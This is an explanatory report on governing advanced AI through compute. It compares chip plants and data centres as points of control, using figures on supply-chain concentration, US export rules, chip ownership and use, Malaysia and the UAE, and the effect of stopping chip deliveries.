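# Chip Plants and Data Centres as Separate Points of Control over Advanced AI

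## From chip plant to running model: the two points of control

Building and running advanced AI systems takes a great deal of computing capacity, or compute. This comes from AI chips, which are processors suited to the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. Only a few chip plants, or fabs, can print the circuits of the best AI chips onto silicon wafers. The finished chips run by the thousand in data centres, which are far more numerous than the plants and spread across far more countries. Plants and data centres are separate points of control. Each is a stage that AI development must pass through and where someone can refuse, set conditions or watch, but controlling one does not by itself give control over the other.

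Malaysia has large AI data centres but no plant that could supply them with chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *DayOne Nusajaya*, largely from satellite images, that one campus near Johor Bahru holds about 584,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the compute that one Nvidia H100 chip supplies.) Taiwan, by contrast, makes most of the chips on which modern supercomputers rely (Taipei Times, 2026) but has few of its own. In Focus Taiwan's *MODA project aims to boost private investment in computing power* (2026), the former digital minister Huang Yen-nun put Taiwan's stock at about 30,000 Nvidia GPUs, compared with some 40,000 in Japan. The nearly twentyfold gap between the one Malaysian campus and all of Taiwan is too large to be explained by the difference in units, although a new GPU counts for more than one H100.

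Taiwan's difficulty lies in land, power and private investment, according to the Taipei Times. Data centres use less than 1% of the island's electricity, and the strain falls on regional grids and substations rather than on total supply, according to The Reporter's *Taiwan's Data Centers Still Use Less Than 1% of the Island's Electricity* (2026). Liu (2026) reported in *AI data center boom in Taiwan faces power, high-voltage line hurdles* that the state utility needs about two years to build a dedicated high-voltage line. A single wafer plant draws around 200 megawatts (MW), according to the utility's chairperson in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan expects power demand to increase by more than 5GW by 2030*. By comparison, the cloud computing centre of NCHC, Taiwan's national computing centre, has 15 MW.

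### One chip, from design to data centre

The leading designers of AI chips are American, and most own no chip plants. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the four largest (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) and lists seven more that it does not track, including Huawei and Meta, so at least eleven firms can design AI chips at some level. A new design takes years, and most of the spending is on engineers. The designer then sends the design files to a foundry, a company whose plants make chips for other firms.

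The foundry builds up the circuit in layers, repeatedly coating the wafer, exposing it to patterned light and etching it. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), the plants cost tens of billions of dollars each and depend on know-how that rivals struggle to copy. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC does about 90% of the most advanced work, and Samsung is the main alternative. VnEconomy's *Ông chủ TSMC “trăn trở” vì ngành bán dẫn Đài Loan* reported that TSMC is investing up to $165 billion in Arizona but intends to keep most of its advanced capacity in Taiwan.

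The logic die that comes off the wafer is a bare piece of silicon, of little use without memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed next to the processor so that data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Micron valued the whole market at $35 billion in 2025.

Advanced packaging joins logic dies and memory stacks, often at a different site from the wafer plant. The dominant process, TSMC's CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC controls essentially all of this capacity, which grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to the industry figures that Epoch AI uses.

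In the same analysis, the plant makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before, by which point the memory must be on hand. Epoch AI assumes 12 weeks for the die in its component dataset. A stoppage at a wafer plant would therefore take three or four months to affect deliveries, and a stoppage in packaging about two.

The term "chip plant" can mislead here, because wafers were not the scarce item in 2025. The four big designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Phones, laptops and other products took most of the remaining dies. A measure against a wafer plant would therefore affect many products besides AI chips, while one against a packaging line would affect almost nothing else.

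After packaging, the chain widens to server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn, which fit the chips into servers and racks with networking, power and cooling parts, usually within weeks. They do this in Asia, the United States and countries near the final site, such as Mexico. Carpinelli and colleagues describe this segment as much harder to trace than those before it. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports a deal in Malaysia for 500 racks with 72 chips each at about $2.5 billion, which is $5 million a rack, or roughly $70,000 a chip. Epoch AI estimates that all the chip components the four big designers used in 2025 cost about $53 billion, excluding racks and buildings.

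Installation takes longer than any step since design, unless the building already stands. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that the developer Khazna had enclosed two 100 MW buildings about twelve months after the campus was announced, and that its chief commercial officer had seen nothing so fast in some thirty years in the industry. Where the grid needs a new line, as in Taiwan, two years is more realistic. The cost is of the same order as a chip plant's. Epoch AI puts the Johor campus at $17.9 billion for 473 MW of computing equipment. But many more companies can build a data centre than a chip plant, and they choose among countries largely on speed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that a one-year delay would cost a US facility more than a doubling of its electricity price would.

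### Training and inference

Once installed, the chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model: the chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips or more, linked by a fast network and working on one job for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time someone asks it a question or an AI agent takes a step. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, by the estimate of Sastry and colleagues, though serving millions of users takes far more. Sastry and colleagues also cite company figures in which inference accounted for 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021 and 90% of Amazon's machine-learning workload. Those figures predate the mass use of chatbots and suggest only that inference was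 already the larger share.

Large training runs are easier to monitor than inference because each needs a large facility, or several working closely together, and there are few such sites. Inference can be spread over many sites, and someone who has copied a model's weights can run it on a small, unmonitored cluster. Stopping deliveries from a chip plant slows the growth of both training and inference, but it does not shut down models that are already running, because chips already delivered keep working.

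The company that trains the model often owns none of this infrastructure. Carpinelli and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Anthropic have met much of their need for computing capacity by renting it from cloud companies.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or weights

Sastry and colleagues base the case for governing AI through compute on four properties. Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI needs big buildings and a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because one can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated among a few suppliers. The table gives their ratings for compute, the other inputs to AI and the resulting trained model. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

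| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Data sets, published algorithms and model weights are harder to control than chips mainly because they can be copied at almost no cost, and the copy works as well as the original. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip has limited throughput, so while one user occupies it, nobody else can use the same capacity. Only a few companies can produce the best trained models, but that concentration is little help once the weights have leaked.

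The paper acknowledges that its argument is limited because some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute required for a given ability. Control of chips and data centres therefore affects industrial-scale AI much more than smaller systems.

Sastry and colleagues treat the four properties as features of compute in general. Someone choosing between plants and data centres needs to know which properties apply to each.

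Chip production is more concentrated than data centres are. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on one supplier of EUV machines, one dominant foundry that also controls the packaging, and three memory makers. China's separate supply chain is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of about 140 data centres above 100 MW in 2023, before most of the present building boom. Ownership of the chips inside them is more concentrated, with five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) holding most of the world's compute.

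The ability to deny access lies mainly with the data centre. A foundry can refuse an order, but once it has delivered the chips, they work without it. The company that holds the chips can cut off a user at any moment, in the crudest case by unplugging the network cable, and can restore access just as easily. Conditions that may have to change therefore belong at the data centre.

Chip plants and data centres are both detectable, partly because they draw so much power. The paper makes this argument about data centres, using the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that draws more than 25 MW. The Johor campus draws nearly twenty times that, and according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the full Abu Dhabi campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand. A 200 MW wafer plant is not much easier to hide. It is harder to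 tell what a data centre is being used for, because most large ones also run ordinary computing and a satellite image does not show which model is in training. Some data centres could also be underground or inside other industrial sites.

Different quantities can also be measured at each point. Records from the plant and the packaging line show how many chips are produced. Only the data centre has records of who used how many chips and for how long, which a rule about training runs would need. The paper's claim that compute is easy to measure and verify holds for people with access to those records, but outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI derived the Johor figure partly from the cooling equipment visible on the site, and it lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

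### Owner, operator, customer and host state

That gap in the Johor entry is common, because up to four parties share control of a working AI chip. The owner can sell the chip or pledge it for a loan. The operator runs the data centre and can disconnect a machine. The customer decides what the chip computes, usually over a network from another country. The host state, where the data centre stands, can license the site, inspect it or cut its power.

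In the $2.5 billion cluster in Malaysia, three parties are to fill the roles of owner, operator, customer and host state. Malaysia is the host state. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, is to be both owner and operator, at least formally. The customer is ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, which may not import these chips into China. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, Aolani stresses that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. However, Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware before the deal, and it is not clear who is paying for the expansion. If an investment fund bought the racks and hired Aolani to run them, each role would belong to a different party, with no visible change in the data centre.

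The customer can be just as hard to identify. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that the British operator Nscale runs more than 2,000 of these chips in Norway for Spring, a Singapore company that turned out to be a ByteDance subsidiary. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly.

None of the four parties makes chips, so even a rich host state can be cut off from new ones. The UAE has land, energy and capital, and its two flagship AI companies, G42 and Core42, can currently buy advanced US chips without a licence. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) explains that this exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless both have become US companies by then, a condition the US rule does not define. After that date they would have to apply to Washington for licences, but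 the chips already in Abu Dhabi would still be running on UAE territory.

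## Finding out who holds each point

Market shares show fairly well who controls chip manufacture, because most of its critical steps have only one to three suppliers of any size. They are less useful for data centres, where the owner, operator, customer and host state each need a separate measurement.

### Shares at each step of manufacture

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would make a market just as concentrated. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the index for most steps of the AI supply chain, largely from 2025 market figures.

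| Step | Largest holder | Share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | Top three firms | 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms | 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

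SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron hold the whole HBM market. SK Hynix has 57%, which leaves 43% for the other two, and only a split of about 22% and 21% between them gives an index of 4,174. A stoppage at Samsung or Micron would therefore remove about a fifth of the world's HBM supply, and a stoppage at SK Hynix would remove more than half.

For advanced logic, Akimitsu gives only a country share, with Taiwan making 92% of leading-edge chips. That figure comes from a 2021 source and is due for revision. Newer figures cover the foundry business as a whole. TSMC's share of world foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Chang and Huang's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). It reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung followed that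 quarter with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which drew on the same data as Focus Taiwan.

Foundry revenue includes cheap chips made on old equipment, so these percentages understate TSMC's position in AI chips. But TSMC is no longer the only company using the newest processes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. The Intel and Samsung products were processors for laptops and phones, however, and neither company has yet shown that it could make AI chips in the volume TSMC does.

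### Why a share understates dependence

A supplier with a large share can raise its price or stop supplying, and Akimitsu uses simple production theory to distinguish the two threats. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. If the input is 1% of the cost, a 10% rise in its price adds 0.1%. But if the product cannot be made without the input, losing the supply stops production, however small θ is. Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal that accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

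Market share also doesn't show how soon another company could replace a supplier, which determines how much customers depend on that supplier. TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026 were $40.2 billion and Samsung's foundry sales were $3.26 billion, so Samsung would have to grow more than twelvefold to replace TSMC. There is little spare capacity elsewhere. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) described continued supply constraints in the advanced processes used for AI processors.

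A chip designer cannot simply send its files to another foundry, even one with spare capacity. Engineers lay out a chip for one foundry's process, and switching to another requires a new layout, new masks (the stencils for the circuit pattern), trial wafers and another round of testing. The designer must also test and approve the memory and the packaging, because a fault in either can ruin an expensive finished part. This can take years, and longer if the second supplier has to build a plant first. A supplier with 20% of a market that takes three years to enter therefore has more power than one with 60% of a market that others can enter in a month.

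### How a US rule reaches a plant in Taiwan

TSMC's main plants are in Taiwan, but the United States can restrict whom they supply through its foreign direct product rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, applies these rules to certain goods made abroad. Each rule sets two conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Second, the chip must meet the rule's criteria for type, destination or customer. A chip that meets both conditions falls under US export law even if it never enters the United States, and the plant needs a US licence to ship it.

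Almost every advanced plant meets the production condition. Three firms hold 74% of the market for chip design software, and two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. According to Akimitsu, five firms supply 70% of wafer-making equipment, and three of the big toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are also American. A foundry that ignored BIS would risk losing its American customers, along with spare parts, servicing and software updates for the machines it already has.

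The rule lets Washington forbid TSMC to ship a chip to a given buyer, but not force TSMC to produce one. Taiwan keeps its own authority over the plants and their exports, and the Netherlands decides on licences for ASML's machines. So in manufacturing too, the company with the largest share is only one of the parties in control.

### Where the chips stand

Estimates of how much of the world's computing capacity is in the United States run from a fifth to three-quarters, depending on what the researchers counted.

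The highest figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), in which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues attributed about 75% of AI supercomputer performance to the United States and 15% to China as of March 2025. They searched company announcements and existing lists for each system with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of its day. They estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, but think the split between countries is broadly representative.

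A middle figure of 54% comes from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the American share of world compute. Synergy's figure is for hyperscale data centres, many of which also do ordinary computing, so it does not directly measure where AI chips are.

The lowest figure comes from a census of cloud regions by researchers at Oxford. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area that a provider offers to customers as a unit. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 regions, of which 132, spread across 33 countries, had AI accelerators. Of those 132, the United States had 26 (20%), China had 22 and the EU had 27. Twenty-four of the countries had hardware suited to training, and the other nine had hardware only for inference. Brazil was the only country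 in South America with any public cloud AI compute, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

The census covered nine providers: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. *人工智能计算主权*, a paper on AI compute sovereignty by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, reports that together they have about 70% of the world market. The method comes from an earlier census, which Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins took in October 2023 and described in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Cloud customers have to choose a region, so providers list which chips each region offers, and the researchers collected those lists.

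Providers do not publish how many chips a region has. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscale cloud companies, and none could or would give a number. The census therefore counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. The interviewees agreed that American regions probably have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, which would help explain why the United States does so much worse in the census than in the count of supercomputers. The census is good for finding out which countries have any public AI compute, but it is a poor guide to how much they have, and it leaves out private clusters, such as those a company builds for its own models.

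### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Hawkins and colleagues use the census to ask which countries have "compute sovereignty", and they find that the answer depends on the level of analysis. They distinguish three:

- territory: how much AI compute is in the country;
- provider: the nationality of the companies that own the data centres;
- chip vendor: the nationality of the companies whose accelerators the data centres use.

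All 33 countries pass a minimal test of territory. If the provider must also be domestic, only the United States, China and a few European countries remain, though the researchers caution that small local providers outside the census may add meaningful capacity. Very few countries could pass the third test, because most of the chips in the census came from Nvidia. Akimitsu puts a single firm's share of the AI accelerator market at 86%.

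A government can improve its position at one level without gaining anything at another. Subsidising a foreign company's data centre brings chips onto national territory, along with demands on power, water and land, but the provider and the chip vendor remain foreign. American companies now sell "sovereign" cloud services to address worries about this dependence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these services give customers more control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange their dependence rather than end it. Huynh's *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* argues that governments should decide which kind of sovereignty they need before paying for it, and ask how much of the other kinds they would give up.

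### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs made up nearly 4 million of those H100 equivalents. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, less than any of the four largest American owners.

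Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI calculates the number sold by dividing the revenue of Nvidia and other vendors by estimated prices. Nvidia says in its earnings reports that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and outside analysts have estimated how much comes from each. Epoch AI then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If that had still been true in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%.

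The method leaves several gaps:

- The data do not show where the chips are. A chip that Microsoft owns in Norway and one that it owns in Texas look the same.
- A large minority of chips goes into a category called "Other", which Epoch AI does not break down.
- Vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server maker, so some of the chips are not yet running.
- Epoch AI assigns ownership informally. A chip that it credits to an AI company may belong partly to a data centre developer or an outside investor, or serve as security for a loan.
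- The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Counting smuggled chips probably would not change the figures much. Five per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is about a million, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Rented compute may matter more, since ByteDance's clusters in Malaysia and Norway do not count as Chinese.

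### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in ownership data because they rent almost all their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates chip use at the end of 2025 for the five developers Epoch AI considers the largest, covering research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
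| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world total is also uncertain, because nobody knows how long it takes to put new chips into operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that operating compute at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100-equivalents if the delay is three months and about 12 million if it is six. The five developers would then have used 38% or 51% of the total. Epoch AI thinks they probably used less than half. The rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and many other uses. A rule that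 applied only to these five companies would therefore not cover much of the world's AI compute.

OpenAI's figure has the best evidence because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2025. The number of chips this could supply depends on their type. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists an H100 as needing about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. The 1.9 GW could therefore supply 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales and estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

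The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, put it at 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, without settling on one. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are even less reliable, because they depend on how each parent company divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses.

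It is also unclear whether to count the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers as the developer's. Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's, because only Anthropic pays for it. Whether it is included can change a developer's total by 10–25%. An estimate of how much compute a developer could redirect to training should probably exclude it in both cases, since the developer may have no operational control over it.

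A data centre's user can change much faster than its owner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its competitor xAI (now part of SpaceX). No chip had to move or change owner. The table shows the position in December 2025, so it still counts that site towards SpaceXAI.

### Who operates the sites

Epoch AI's datasets do not cover operators systematically. For sites outside the United States, the broadest public source is the dataset by Richardson and colleagues, which covers 775 data centre projects in 123 countries and about $360 billion of existing and planned investment. The researchers searched country by country for news articles, government announcements and industry reports until the third quarter of 2024, and checked each entry by hand. They used investment value as a stand-in for compute because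 most projects do not publish how many chips they have.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

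The researchers could not identify the operator of more than half of the projects. Some of these projects were only planned and may not have had an operator yet. The projects without a known operator were smaller on average but still accounted for over a third of the money. Among projects with a known operator, American companies had about 75% of the value.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with Synergy's to estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim authority over. They add the 54% on American soil to 48% of the remaining 46%, which makes 76%. The same calculation gives 80% for AI data centres. The missing operators could only raise the estimate, which would reach 93% if all of them were American. Chinese data centres are poorly covered, and a fuller count of them would lower the American share. The figure is only an initial estimate, as the researchers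 themselves say.

The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it. Those can be different companies, and the one that runs the building may know little about the work done on the servers. The researchers also say that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value, but that figure combines the American 48% with the whole Chinese 5%, most of which is inside China. Excluding what Chinese companies operate in China, the foreign share is about 49%.

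### Why the operator's home state has a claim

The operator's nationality matters because international law recognises more than one basis for a state's authority. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Ireland and the United States may therefore both regulate an American company that has a data centre in Ireland. Richardson and colleagues call the operator a "jurisdictional hook", meaning a legal basis for regulating a site that would otherwise be outside a state's authority.

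The home state can act without entering the building. It can send an order to the company's head office, which it can fine or prosecute, and the head office can pass the order to its staff abroad or carry it out over the network. The United States and China already have similar laws for data, which oblige their companies to hand it over on request, wherever the servers are. Whether a government could use operators in the same way to keep records of compute or enforce limits on it depends on what operators are able to do.

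A legal claim is weaker than control, because the host state may forbid what the home state orders and can enforce the ban through its police, its courts and the electricity supply. Lehdonvirta and colleagues put more weight on territory because laws that reach into other countries are hard to enforce and other states often contest them. Richardson and colleagues likewise expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host states.

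More than two states can be involved. At the Norwegian site where Nscale runs chips for a ByteDance subsidiary, Norway has a claim over the site and Britain has a claim over the operator. Singapore can regulate the subsidiary and China can regulate the parent company, while the United States sets export conditions for the Nvidia chips.

### Malaysia by each measure

Malaysia looks like a major or minor AI power depending on what is measured. In the October 2023 census, it had a single cloud region, whose best chip was the V100, launched by Nvidia in 2017. Lehdonvirta and colleagues would class it as part of the "Compute South", the countries whose chips are better suited to running models than to training them. Three years later, Epoch AI estimated one campus near Johor Bahru at 584,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as SpaceXAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. Much of the difference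 is real growth, but part comes from the method, because a census of nine or fewer public cloud providers does not count a campus that a company leases to private tenants.

| Question | Answer for Malaysia | State with the clearest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the chips stand? | In Malaysia, with about 584,000 H100-equivalents at one campus | Malaysia |
| Who owns them? | Unknown at the Johor campus; formally Aolani Cloud in the ByteDance deal | Unclear |
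| Who operates the site? | Aolani Cloud in the ByteDance deal | Malaysia, as host |
| Who uses them? | ByteDance in that deal | China |
| Who designed the chips? | Nvidia in that deal | United States |
| Who made them? | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan, with US limits on sales |

Malaysia has authority over the data centres it hosts, but that does not by itself reveal who owns the chips or what the customers compute. Epoch AI's ownership data would not help, because they don't include locations and they group owners outside the largest companies under "Other". Announcements are an unreliable substitute, because Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other setbacks for 30% of Malaysian projects, compared with 12% across the whole dataset.

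The 2023 census found three cloud regions in the UAE, none with GPUs, but the country now has a large campus under construction and two domestic companies, G42 and Core42, that buy advanced chips in their own name. The UAE therefore does better than Malaysia on the provider's nationality, though not on the chip vendor's. It may lose that advantage if G42 and Core42 become American companies to keep their licence exemption, because the United States would then have a nationality claim over them, even though the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

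## Choosing where to act: what each point can and cannot decide

A restriction on chip plants affects only the supply of new AI chips. A restriction on data centres can immediately stop one customer or one training run, provided the authorities know where the chips are, but it does not make chips scarcer. The choice between the two depends heavily on how fast the total number of chips in existence is growing.

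### The arithmetic of stock and flow

If the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor g each year and owners never retire a chip, the past year's production makes up 1 − 1/g of the stock, because the stock a year ago was 1/g of its present size. Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025, which would make about two-thirds of the compute at the end of that year less than a year old.

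If chip deliveries stop for a year, the world's stock of compute stays at its present size instead of tripling, so it ends the year at a third of what it would have been. Every existing chip still runs, so users as a group keep the capacity they started with.

Growth has slowed somewhat. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock can grow at a different rate from these additions. About 13.3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, they will add 33.3 million and bring the stock to 53.3 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that pace, the stock's annual growth will settle towards 2.5-fold. At that rate, 60% of all compute is less than a year old, so a one-year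 stop in new supply would leave the world with 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

Retirement changes the result a little. If owners retire a share r of the starting stock each year, and g is growth after retirements, a one-year stop leaves (1 − r)/g. Estimates of a chip's working life vary widely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives three to six years as likely, while Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues for one to three. The blogger Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020.

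Most chips in a fast-growing stock are young, so fewer than a third retire each year even if each chip lasts three years. With g = 2.5, about 10% of chips are in their final year if every chip lasts exactly three years, and fewer than 1% are if every chip lasts six. This helps explain why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out and describes their likely effect on the total as small.

| Yearly growth of the stock (g) | Life of a chip | Retired each year (r) | Stock less than a year old | Left after a one-year stop, compared with no stop |
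|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No retirement | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 2.5 | No retirement | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 2.5 | Three years | 10% | 64% | 36% |
| 2.5 | Two years | 29% | 71% | 29% |

During a real stop, owners would probably keep old chips running longer because they could not buy replacements. But the stock would still age if the stop were long. If chips failed at three years, 10% of the stock would disappear in the first year, 26% in the second and the remaining 64% in the third.

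In the table, time starts on the day deliveries stop, which is later than the day a government orders the stop. Deliveries would continue for about 16 weeks after an order to halt wafer production. With g = 2.5 and no retirement, the world would have 53% of the expected compute a year after the order. An order to halt packaging, where the delay is about eight weeks, would leave 46%.

Stopping chip production might hold back the spread of AI agents more than a count of H100-equivalents suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, which means running models as agents, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity. The higher figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. If the stock of this capacity kept growing at that rate, a one-year stop in production would leave the world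 with 22% of what it would otherwise have had.

### How much of the stock a data centre control can reach

A data centre control could cover all existing AI compute from its first day, but only at sites that someone has found. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, as of September 2026. A government with legal authority over the five hyperscalers could cover more by asking for their records, since they owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. The rest belongs to many smaller owners, and some of it no longer appears in official records. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

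Any list of sites goes out of date as the stock of chips grows. If a list covered every chip today and all new chips went to unlisted sites, it would cover only 40% of the stock a year later (with g = 2.5). Keeping the list current requires information about chip deliveries, which is one argument for tracking chips before data centres in an agreement between states.

The largest sites should be easier to keep track of. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year. The world's total compute has grown more slowly, so the biggest site holds a growing share of it. A rule that applies only to the largest training runs therefore needs a much shorter list of sites than a rule about all AI use.

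### Comparing the two points

| | Chip plants | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Deliveries fall after two to four months, and the effect then builds up over years | Minutes to days at a known site |
| Precision | All buyers, or particular buyers and chip types | One customer, or one training run if the operator can identify it |
| Reversibility | Lost output is gone, and new capacity takes years | The operator can reconnect the customer |
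| Visibility of use | None, only the number and type of chips | Who used how many chips and for how long |
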